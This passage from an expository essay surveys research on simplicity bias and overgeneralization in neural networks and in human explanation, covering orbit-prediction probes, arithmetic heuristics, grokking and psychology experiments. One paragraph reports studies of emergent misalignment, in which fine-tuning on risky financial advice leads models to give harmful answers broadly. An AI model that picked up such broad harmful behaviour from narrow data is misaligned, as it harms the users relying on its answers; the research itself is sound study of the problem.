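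The models seemed to learn to avoid phrases like "laughed me" from abstract patterns that held across many verbs. One theory is that children learn this by hearing people say "made me laugh" instead. When the experimenters removed such sentences from the training data, they found no sign that the models learned individual verbs this way.

Complicated rules also take more data to learn, which fits the arithmetic. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), the small language model BabyBERTa needed thousands of example sentences to learn a rule about word order, but only a few hundred for a simpler rule. Infants can learn the word-order rule from fewer than ten examples, presumably because they already have something that makes it shorter to state. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data does the same for a network. If earlier training reduced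 the extra bits needed to state the drug's exceptions from 500 to 100, the learner would adopt them after 2,000 patients instead of 10,000. A large language model may therefore learn an exception from far fewer examples than a new network would need.

### The preference for simple functions

Networks favour simple rules even before training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers set a network's parameters at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. A simple function, whose 128 answers follow a compressible pattern, came up far more often than a complicated one. A function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is its complexity in bits,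 which is close to the prior used in minimum description length. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel out and complicated functions do not crowd out simple ones.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any training set of this size perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Networks with the usual simplicity bias did well when the correct function was simple. They did much worse on those functions when the researchers weakened the bias by starting training from larger random values. Both kinds of network did badly on very complicated functions.

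Mingard and colleagues also looked closely at the networks' errors on three functions. The network with the usual bias most often learned a function simpler than the correct one, while the network with the weaker bias typically learned a more complicated one. An ordinary network therefore tends to miss real exceptions more often than it adds false ones. This is direct evidence of a tendency to overgeneralize, although the functions were much simpler than a scientific theory.

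The tendency suits some tasks better than others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace it largely to the activation function, a formula that every unit in a network applies to its input. They searched by computer for better formulas on more than twenty datasets. For classifying images, they found little improvement on the standard formula. For tables of data, numerical predictions and some kinds of arithmetic, they found formulas that helped networks learn more complicated functions and get better results. In a table, a small change such as a different day of the week can change the answer abruptly, whereas two images that look alike usually show the same thing.

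They also tested images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to identify the correct answer. The standard network learned to use only the digit, and it did no better than chance when the digit was uninformative. With a different activation function, the network relied more on the photograph. Since developers choose the activation function, they have some control over how strongly a network is biased toward simple rules.

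One philosophical objection is that simplicity may not be a reason to trust a network at all. Classical learning theory shows that if a learner chooses from a limited enough class of functions, its results on the training data will probably be a good guide to its results on new cases. The class available to a modern network is not limited enough, because the network can learn even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Many researchers therefore explain the success of these networks by the simplicity of the particular function each one learns. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this is a different claim, and that they know of no theorem to support it. The classical proof depends on the size of the class, and works just as well for a small class of very complicated functions. Newer proofs, called PAC-Bayes bounds, apply to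 individual networks, but they give useful guarantees only if the functions that fit the data are also simple by a standard chosen in advance, which is an assumption about the problem.

A theory's description length also depends on the language it is stated in. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, discusses an extreme case in which a theorist invents a symbol, Ξ, that stands for everything the theory says, and then writes the whole theory as Ξ = 0. Any theory of everything, however muddled, is very short in that language. Scorzato answers that a theory should also specify which quantities people can measure directly, and that for most real theories nobody could measure Ξ with an ordinary margin of error. A neural network's design and training method effectively fix its language, so a new activation function can change what counts as simple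 for the network.

These objections affect only part of the case for correction. In a language with short names for the rare conditions, the longer rule about the drug might take 150 bits instead of 600, and the learner would adopt it after 1,000 patients. But the broad rule would still lose 0.05 bits per patient, because that loss depends only on the rule's probabilities and what happens to the patients. With enough data, a learner using any reasonable language will drop a broad rule that fails on those data. The objections do undermine confidence about cases unlike the training data, where theories that fit equally well make different predictions and the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias.

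A similar choice arises in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. If the examples contain risky financial advice, the model could learn to give bad advice about money or to give harmful answers about everything. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe how models often learn the broader behaviour, though unevenly, and cite earlier work suggesting that it is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one. They tried several training schedules on one such dataset, and none clearly avoided the broad effect while teaching the examples equally well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it brittle. At first, training on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the harmful behaviour and even to prevent further bad training from restoring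 it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, bad training brought the behaviour back. These results concern how models behave, and a model that gives reckless answers on every subject need not favour any single explanation of the world.

### Questions that the data never settle

Prediction error can correct a theory only on questions whose outcomes appear in training. If the hospital sends patients with rare conditions elsewhere, its records will contain hardly any failures, and a network trained on them will keep the broad rule however many patients it sees. Similarly, a learner with precise data on every planet except Mercury would have had little reason to doubt Newton's law. (Experiments on planetary orbits raise a separate problem, which is that a network may predict the orbits well without learning the law.)

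The outcomes a language model learns to predict are words. Some of these words report what happened in the world, such as election results, laboratory measurements and company bankruptcies, and a model with a bad theory of those will make errors that training can reduce. But when a text explains why an election was lost, the next words report only what some commentator believed, so training to predict them rewards the model for imitating commentators, whether or not they are right. Approval training does not correct this, because raters seldom know the true cause either.

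Even when correct answers appear in the text, prediction may not favour them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable internal quantities) gave the correct solution 59% of the probability shared between it and all the errors that could have been generated. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, the figure was 49%, and models with up to 3 billion parameters did no better. The false rule was as predictable as the true one, so training to predict did not correct it. When the false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the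 models gave the false answer a higher probability in 90% of the pairs tested.

Krestnikov originally thought that models preferred correct answers because of description length, and that this preference would therefore be stronger when the false rule took longer to state. The experiment to test this used false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The correct solution's share did not rise with the length of the false rule: it was about 56% against the shortest and 51% against the longest. Krestnikov withdrew the claim. The shortest rule was consistent, so models do sometimes slightly favor the correct solution over a consistent false rule, for unclear reasons. The result need not contradict Marty and colleagues. In their experiment a network could replace one rule with another, whereas a model that has to predict both correct and incorrect solutions does best by learning both rules,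 whatever their length.

The most ambitious theories often concern questions of this kind, such as why empires fall or what a secret group intends. A language model may predict share prices cautiously and still blame manipulators when a user asks why prices rose, because its training data include the prices but don't show whether any manipulators met.

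## The case that neural networks learn many local rules instead of one theory

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be but couldn't explain what made it move that way. A network trained on orbits might get only as far as Kepler did, or it might fall short of him and learn a collection of rules that each work for some orbits. The third view holds that networks usually learn such a collection. Training rewards good predictions whether they come from one rule or hundreds, and the simplicity bias favors a single rule only where that rule is also easier for the network to learn.

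Accurate predictions can't show whether a network has learned one theory or many local rules, because both can predict equally well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore use a test they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a trained network learns something new.

### How the probe works

Their simplest example is a walker on a row of five squares, who starts on the first square and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. A network learns to predict the next move from the moves so far. After training, none of the networks they tested predicted a move off the end of the row. A network could avoid such moves by tracking which square the walker is on, or by learning clues that the walker has reached an end.

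The tester first decides what the network ought to have learned, which here is that only the walker's current square matters, not the route to it. Vafa and colleagues call the current square the state. The tester then gives each square a random label of 0 or 1, marks each of 100 sequences of moves with the label of the square where it ends, and briefly trains a copy of the network on them. The copy then predicts labels for new sequences. The tester repeats this 100 times, with new random labels and a fresh copy each time, and compares the predictions for pairs of sequences. Two sequences that end on the same square should get the same label every time, while two that end on different squares should often get different labels. Both comparisons are necessary because a network that labelled everything 0 would pass the first and fail the second.

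Each comparison gives a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. On a row of five squares, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better on shorter rows.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares. Here the state is the whole board. The transformer's top-ranked next move was legal more than 99% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. A transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello made the network worse at telling boards apart.

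This seems to happen because different boards can allow the same next moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards that allowed different ones. It had learned to ignore differences that did not affect the next prediction, and it kept ignoring them when a new task made them important. This is a kind of overgeneralization, so a network can fail to learn the right theory by merging cases as well as by splitting them.

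Despite its low scores, the network learned something about the board from the games. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which player had more pieces, the transformer that had already been trained on games was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not.

### Five formulas for gravity

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' paths. On systems it had not seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is. But the probe showed little sign of Newton's mechanics. The network often made different predictions for orbits with nearly the same masses, positions and velocities, and similar predictions for orbits where these were very different.

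The experimenters then tested whether the network could predict the gravitational force between a planet and the sun. According to Newton, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They gave the network 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A very simple method, which looked up the two most similar cases by their true masses, positions and velocities, did well with the same number of examples.

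Next, they trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Formula for the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 ÷ sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 ÷ *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
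| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. In those three, the force varies by less than a factor of two whatever the masses are, although the planets' masses in the simulations varied by a factor of 10,000. When the experimenters applied the same search to the simple look-up method, it returned Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves "as if it constructs different laws for each sample". The "as if" is important because all five samples came from one network after one round of training on forces, and a program that searches for a short formula to describe a messy function may well return a different poor answer each time. The result is good evidence that no single simple law describes the network's forces, but weaker evidence that the network contains five laws, or any particular number.

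The comparison with the look-up method is also a little unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. The experimenters made up for this by giving the network the force at two moments in each test orbit, but the look-up method had the masses themselves. Two of their other tests avoid the problem. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass did not matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths together reveal both masses, and the search returned *m*₁ ÷ *e*^*r*, which at least weakens with distance but isn't Newton's law.

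Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models had trained on text that included plenty of physics. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models had to recognise a familiar law from unlabelled numbers. Five solar systems are too few to say how often these models would miss the law, and newer models might do better.

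### From ellipses to forces

The network may have failed to learn the law because it could not measure distance. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own list of numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring positions therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the trained network had learned this layout only roughly. The best linear prediction of a planet's position from these numbers had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Such inaccurate positions would make it very hard for the network to calculate a force that depends on the square of a distance.

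Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. To predict many steps ahead, these networks had to feed their own predictions back in, and small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, these transformers predicted orbits better than versions that used intervals, whatever the amount of training data.

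The transformers still did not learn Newton's law when they could look back at 100 positions. Liu and colleagues could read the size and orientation of the planet's ellipse from a transformer's internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. When the transformer could see only the two latest positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

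Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. For a short time step *t*, in units that give the sun's pull a strength of 1:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − *t*² × (current position ÷ *r*³)

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one is the pull of the sun. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a step of 0.2. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull subtracts 0.2², or 0.04, from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the planet's true position to three decimal places. A network given only two points has too little of the orbit to trace its shape, so it has a greater need for something like the last term.

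This suggests that a network's design does a lot to decide how general its theory will be. The same kind of transformer learned a blurred map, an ellipse or a force, depending on how the experimenters presented the positions and how far back it could look. But the ellipse made better predictions than the force, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two networks by their errors would keep the Keplerian one. (Kepler's ellipse isn't a patchwork, either. It is one rule for every orbit, but it says nothing about tides.)

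The first two changes Liu and colleagues made are simple and general, as they say, but they chose the window of two positions because they already knew what kind of equation Newton's law is. Someone studying an unknown law would have to try many windows and could not tell from their predictions which one was right. Their task was also easier than the original because every sun pulled equally strongly and every sequence used the same time step. Reading the force from a network also does not prove that the network would use it in a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests.

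### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Researchers have also found patchworks of rules inside language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models answer short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They found single units in the network that responded to simple patterns, and no step-by-step method like the one children learn. One unit was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell in a certain range. Each rule was too weak to give the answer alone, but together they made 158 the most probable number.

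About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of them matched a pattern the researchers could describe. When the researchers switched off the units for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. In a model whose training history was available, the rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method. Llama3-8B reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol. A model that reads digit by digit might learn something closer to the column subtraction taught in school, which requires separate digits.

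Models can also overgeneralize rules of thumb. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked newer models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The reliable method is to convert both lengths to the same unit, but the models' preferences better fitted a cruder method that adds a preference for the larger number to a preference for the larger unit. For one model, when the lengths were within about 60% of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences, while these two cues explained 76%. Choosing the larger number works when the units are the same, but the model also did this when they differed, where the rule can fail. A system can therefore overgeneralize often without having anything like a grand theory. Sasaki and colleagues tested only short answers,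 so a model that first writes out the conversion might avoid these errors.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest statement of the third view. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The second had the same structure but learned to copy the finished picture through ordinary training. In the first network, the skull's symmetry appears early and the later layers build on it. Changing a single connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the second, the two sides of the skull have little in common until the final layer, and changing a connection produces meaningless distortions.

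Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of network fractured, because it handles one idea with several separate mechanisms, and entangled, because mechanisms that should be separate interfere with one another. They trace the difference partly to the order of learning, since Picbreeder's users had found symmetry long before they found a skull. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers a more general explanation, that unified solutions are rare among all the solutions to a given problem. But training on a single picture does little to favor a general rule about skulls. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on a great many skulls might represent their symmetry once, for all of them.

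They also see hints of fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 got such questions right for every kind of object. It may have learned one way of adding, or enough separate ways to cover the questions people ask, and we can't tell which from its answers.

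### From memorizing to a general rule

Some small networks do replace a patchwork with a rule. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones until, much later in training, it starts to get them right. The usual task is modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on this task in 384 configurations. Doubling the data made the change happen roughly four times sooner, while doubling the network's width made it happen only about 1.2 times sooner. Whether it happened at all depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small. We would expect this effect of data from description length, because more examples lengthen a memorized list but not a rule.

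A network can start to generalize without a separate general mechanism taking over from a memorizing one. In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) found that a transformer instead recoded a mechanism already spread across the network. Some networks do not make the change at all. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer reached about 98% on the kinds of addition and subtraction it had practised but stayed at 0% on a combination held back from training, however long it trained. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that networks can improve suddenly without forming the general mechanism that researchers expected to find behind the improvement, and that even networks with the mechanism have limited success with new facts.

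All these experiments concern what a network computes while producing a short answer or a single prediction. A language model that reasons at length can write down a general method and follow it, even if its arithmetic relies on rules of thumb. AI systems have also found general results despite the patchworks of rules inside their networks. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that a wide range of optimization problems are hard even to approximate. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof depends on a completely new construction.

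## Does explaining make people overgeneralize?

The view that AI systems trained on human writing would learn to prefer broad theories assumes that people prefer them and that this preference leads people to make mistakes. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, mostly with imaginary vehicles, diseases and magic spells, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. In some experiments, explaining made people hold on to a general rule despite its exceptions, but in others, people avoided the broader of two explanations.

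### Ten vehicles and two exceptions

In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Participants read a short description of a vehicle, guessed its category, saw the answer and then had seven seconds to study it. Some had to explain aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, while the others said aloud whatever they were thinking. Everyone repeated the ten vehicles until they got all of them right or had completed 15 rounds.

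Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised ten colours could get a perfect score. Participants could also use climate as a shortcut, since a Dax had a feature suited to cold places, such as heavy insulation, and a Kez had one suited to hot places, such as light insulation. For some participants this pattern always held. For the rest, two of the ten vehicles broke it, and the experimenters chose the pair at random in each round. Someone in this second group who relied on climate would therefore get eight out of ten every round, and could not improve by memorising the exceptions.

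When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never reached a perfect score, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When it had none, the explainers seemed to learn a little faster, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. In tests afterwards, the explainers were better at matching climate features to categories and worse at matching colours to them. If a vehicle's colour pointed to one category and its climate feature to the other, they followed the climate feature more often. They did this even when the pattern had been perfect, so explaining had left them knowing less about individual vehicles, though they happened not to need that knowledge.

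The second experiment replaced the objects with people. Its 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity and which rarely did. Each individual had a name and a picture, and there were two patterns in who gave, one based on age and one on personality. For example, the younger, more outgoing people might rarely give. In the harder version, each pattern had two exceptions. Every participant saw each individual five times, and the control group expected to explain the behaviour later instead of explaining it as they went along.

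Explaining made no detectable difference when the patterns were perfect. When the patterns had exceptions, explainers made more mistakes than the control group, by about half a standard deviation. They did significantly worse on individuals who broke a pattern, and this gap had appeared by the second round and was still there in the fifth. They did only slightly worse on individuals who fitted both patterns, and that difference could have been chance. The direct test of whether explaining did more harm on exceptions than on other cases fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). Williams and colleagues suspect that when one pattern failed, explainers switched to the other instead of giving up on patterns.

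Extra effort or attention would not produce these results, because either should have helped people learn the colours as well as the climates. Talking aloud can't be the reason, since both groups in the first experiment did it. The instructions did not mention general rules, and asking why a particular vehicle is a Dax might even have drawn attention to its peculiarities. Williams and colleagues, following Friedman and Kitcher, propose that people feel they have explained something when they see it as a case of a broad pattern. "It is a Dax because it is blue" hardly sounds like an explanation, even though it was a perfectly reliable answer in this experiment.

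Being asked to explain might also lead people to think there is a good reason to find. The second experiment largely addresses this concern, because the control group also expected to give explanations. The results fit Wojtowicz and DeDeo's suggestion that people overgeneralize when they overvalue unification. But Williams and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out the harm, and they note that in mathematics and science lessons the benefits of looking for patterns may well outweigh the harm.

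### Exceptions that people could predict

A rule with exceptions is untidy and makes wrong predictions. To find out which of these bothers people when they explain, Kon and Lombrozo made the exceptions predictable in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*. Participants studied eight creatures from an imaginary planet, half of which ate flies and half crabs. The obvious pattern, that fly-eaters lived on land and crab-eaters in water, held for six of them. A less obvious rule fitted all eight: fly-eaters' snouts pointed up and crab-eaters' snouts pointed down.

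For some participants, the two creatures that broke the habitat pattern had nothing in common, while for others both were newborns, which hatch in the opposite environment from the adults. The second group could predict every creature's food from its habitat and age, so they had no reason to look further if accuracy was all they wanted.

In two experiments, with 319 and 103 participants after exclusions, people who explained found the snout rule more often than people who wrote down their thoughts. Kon and Lombrozo found no sign that predictable exceptions changed this, and conclude that explainers look for a simple rule without exceptions even when they can already predict perfectly. But among participants who saw the newborns, the group that tests this conclusion most directly, explaining had no significant effect in either experiment. In the second experiment, the overall effect of explaining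 also dropped out of the analysis when they included people who had failed the attention checks. Predictable exceptions did make the habitat rule more acceptable. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the snout rule 2.4 points better than the habitat rule when the exceptions were arbitrary, but only 1.2 points better when they were newborns.

The creatures had a perfect rule and the vehicles with exceptions did not, so the same persistence would help participants master the creatures but hinder them with the vehicles. Explainers may have failed to master the vehicles because they kept using the climate rule even though it was wrong twice in every round, or because they rejected it and kept looking for a better one. Only the first is overgeneralization in the strict sense. Recordings of what participants said might have shown which happened, but a computer error destroyed nearly all of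 them.

Explaining can also stop people from noticing a second pattern. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* reports a study of 340 adults in which the best way to predict outcomes was to combine several imperfect patterns. Participants who explained the outcomes with a single comparison were less likely to discover the other patterns.

### Rules for chance outcomes

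People also find rules where there are none. *People generate naïve theories to explain probabilistic outcomes* (Bosch, 2025) used a mock online game in which, for instance, four out of six bananas lost a player ten points and the other two had no effect. A significant majority of participants came up with a rule, such as that the bananas that lost points were fresher, whether or not the rule had any predictive power.

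Such rules are easy to find once the results are known. Suppose each of the six bananas has an even chance of having some feature, such as a brown spot. The probability that this feature perfectly separates the four costly bananas from the two free ones is 1 in 32. Someone who considers 22 unrelated features therefore has about an even chance of finding one that does, and someone who tolerates an exception or two needs far fewer. Anyone who counts such a fit as evidence is scoring as carelessly as Adler's admirers did. Bosch describes the work as exploratory, so it is weak evidence of how common the habit is outside such games.

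### One cause or two

The best-known human preference among explanations is for fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007) studied it in four experiments in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*. According to Bonawitz, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *Ockham's Razor as Inductive Bias in Preschooler's Causal Explanations*, participants read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. Participants chose the most satisfying explanation.

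Preferring one disease is usually sensible. If each disease affects one alien in a hundred independently, an alien has a 1 in 100 chance of catching the first and only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching both of the others. But Lombrozo varied how common the diseases were, so that the pair was sometimes more probable than the single disease. People took this into account, though not enough. Johnston, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Versus Heuristic Accounts of Explanation in Children*, put the shortfall at a factor of about four, so a person might still choose the single disease when the pair was three times as likely. Participants who made this mistake then overestimated how common the single disease was. Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to estimate prior probabilities when they lack clear information about them.

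Young children do something similar. Bonawitz and her colleagues showed preschoolers a toy with a globe and a fan. A red chip set off the globe, a green chip set off the fan, and a blue chip set off both. The experimenter then pretended to tip a bag of chips into the toy by accident, and both parts started. When one blue chip was as likely to have fallen in as a red and a green together, more children chose the blue chip. More children chose the two-chip answer as it became more probable, but even when it was six times as likely, over 30% still said blue. Some may have thought that one chip was more likely to fall out than two, although the researchers give reasons to doubt this.

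The preference for simple explanations depends on how the causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that it was strongest when people chose between one cause and two to explain two independent effects. It was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. Johnson (2017), in *Cognition as Sense-Making*, argues that people have some habits that favour simple explanations and others that favour complex ones, and that context determines which prevail. The strongest preference is the relevant one here because it is for a single cause that explains separate facts.

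### Effects that nobody has checked

All the facts in the alien's case were known. An explanation can also predict things that nobody has checked, and psychologists call the number of these unchecked predictions its latent scope. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, told participants about two spells. Delimenta causes lumps and spots, Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps, and nothing else causes any of them. Daryl has lumps, and nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Either spell would certainly have caused the lumps, so if the spells are equally common, they are equally likely to be responsible.

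Most participants nevertheless chose Delimenta, the spell with fewer unchecked effects. They understood the task, because when Daryl had bumps, which only Homorula could cause, 95% of answers named Homorula. In a medical version, some blood test results had not yet come back. Participants again thought the narrower disease was more likely, and making it half or twice as common as the other disease had no detectable effect.

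The researchers also tested everyday explanations. In one puzzle, George dyes his hair black and then shaves it all off. The narrow explanation is that he discovered lice, and the broad one is that he is going through a midlife crisis, which could explain many other things he does. Across ten such puzzles, participants chose the narrow explanation 64% of the time. The researchers admit that the explanations may also have differed in how probable they were. They suggest that people give an explanation credit for each predicted effect they have observed and mark it down for each one they have not.

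Stephan offers a less damning account. It centres on a problem from Sussman, Khemlani and Oppenheimer's *Latent scope bias in categorization*, which used it to show the same bias in how people categorize things. Half the members of an Amazonian tribe are hunters and half are spear fishermen. Both carry spears, but the fishermen also carry nets. You meet a tribesman with a spear and don't know whether he has a net. Those facts alone make him equally likely to be either, but a net is hard to miss. If you would see a fisherman's net nine times out of ten, then not seeing one makes the man ten times as likely to be a hunter as a fisherman.

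Stephan changed the tribe's features and the way participants answered. In one version, the tribe wore feathered headdresses and the fishermen also had a golden molar, which a stranger would probably not notice. Some participants had to choose between hunter and fisherman, while others answered on a scale with "equally likely" in the middle. The table compares their answers with those from other problems.

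| Problem | Form of answer | Narrower explanation | Broader explanation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spells | Written freely | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Two spells, equally common | Forced choice | 80% | 20% | not offered |
| Spear and net | Forced choice | 80% | 20% | not offered |
| Spear and net | Scale | 24% | 2% | 74% |
| Headdress and golden molar | Forced choice | 93% | 7% | not offered |
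| Headdress and golden molar | Scale | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two diseases, "most satisfying" | Written freely | 55% | 8% | 37% |
| Two diseases, "most likely" | Written freely | 62% | 6% | 32% |

Nobody who could answer "equally likely" showed the bias when the missing feature was hard to see. Among those who had to choose, some found other reasons to pick the hunter, such as that fishermen would be out on the water. Stephan adds that "satisfying" is ambiguous when describing an illness, because a patient would rather have the disease with fewer symptoms.

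The two disease problems in the table come from the reply by Khemlani and colleagues (2024). Participants could write that either disease was possible, but most answers still named the narrower one, even when the question was about likelihood. The reply also lists 44 studies, the great majority of which found the bias. It does not fully answer Stephan, though, because the new problems did not explain why some symptoms were unconfirmed, so participants could reasonably have supposed that those symptoms were absent. In a supplementary study, Stephan told some participants that coffee had spilled on the laboratory results, and found a significant bias only among those not given this explanation.

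An experiment with children avoids this difficulty. Johnston and her colleagues showed 31 four- and five-year-olds a machine on which one coin turned a fan, while a coin of another colour turned the fan and switched on a light. The experimenter covered the light, drew a coin from a bag with five of each colour and put it in the machine. The fan turned, and 24 children (77%) guessed that the coin was the fan-only one. With the light covered, they had a reason for not seeing it, although the question still pushed them to name one colour. When the bag held eight fan-and-light coins and two fan-only coins, just 11 of 32 children chose the fan-only coin, so strong odds against that coin outweighed the bias in most children.

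A third account, called inferred evidence, explains more of these results. It holds that people guess whether an unchecked effect is present from how common it is in general. Suppose one person in twenty has bumps. Daryl's chance of having them is one half, since one of two equally common spells hit him, but someone who uses the general figure will think bumps unlikely and rule out Homorula. This account implies that the preference should vanish when the unchecked effect is common, as it did in several experiments, including one of Stephan's. Stephan objects that participants hardly ever mentioned rarity when they gave their reasons. Khemlani and colleagues reply that people may not be aware of making the assumption. If they are right, people hold a further prediction against an explanation only when the predicted effect is unusual.

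### Which preferences a model would copy

People seem to favour explanations that cover the known facts with one cause or one rule. The evidence is strong for causes and reasonably good for rules. People don't generally prefer explanations that also predict unobserved facts, and often avoid them, though less reliably than the first studies suggested. By these standards, Newton's law of gravitation deserved credit for explaining the tides and the known orbits, but not for implying a planet that nobody had seen.

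People who are cautious about unseen facts can still overgeneralize once they have chosen an explanation. Johnson reports that when people use an explanation to predict, they treat it as certainly true, even if they had judged it only likely. Someone could therefore avoid diagnosing the broader of two diseases and still apply the narrower one to the next patient with too much confidence.

If a language model imitated these human preferences, it would lean towards one diagnosis for a patient's four symptoms when two common illnesses were more probable. It would also tend to leave out what else the diagnosis predicts, such as an abnormal blood test, which a doctor would need in order to check the diagnosis. Its explanations would look complete and be difficult to refute. However, it would have no special reason to prefer a theory of everything, because such a theory implies many things that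 nobody has observed. Human preferences therefore only partly support the first view.

The human results also suggest that asking for explanations might itself do harm. A tester could check whether a model makes more mistakes on exceptions when it has to explain each case. The test could use the ten vehicles or the kind of number series with one exception that researchers have already given to language models.

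Warnings in the training text may not protect a model from these habits. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) studied economic biases in ChatGPT-4o and Qwen. The models gave losses more weight than equal gains, even when the prompt explicitly described this loss aversion as a bias. When the prompt contained a detailed scientific report, the models' own choices were more biased if the report described a larger bias. These are older models, and reading a report in a prompt is different from training on it. But a model that learned about overgeneralization from a psychology textbook might still overgeneralize like the participants in the studies, despite the textbook's warnings.

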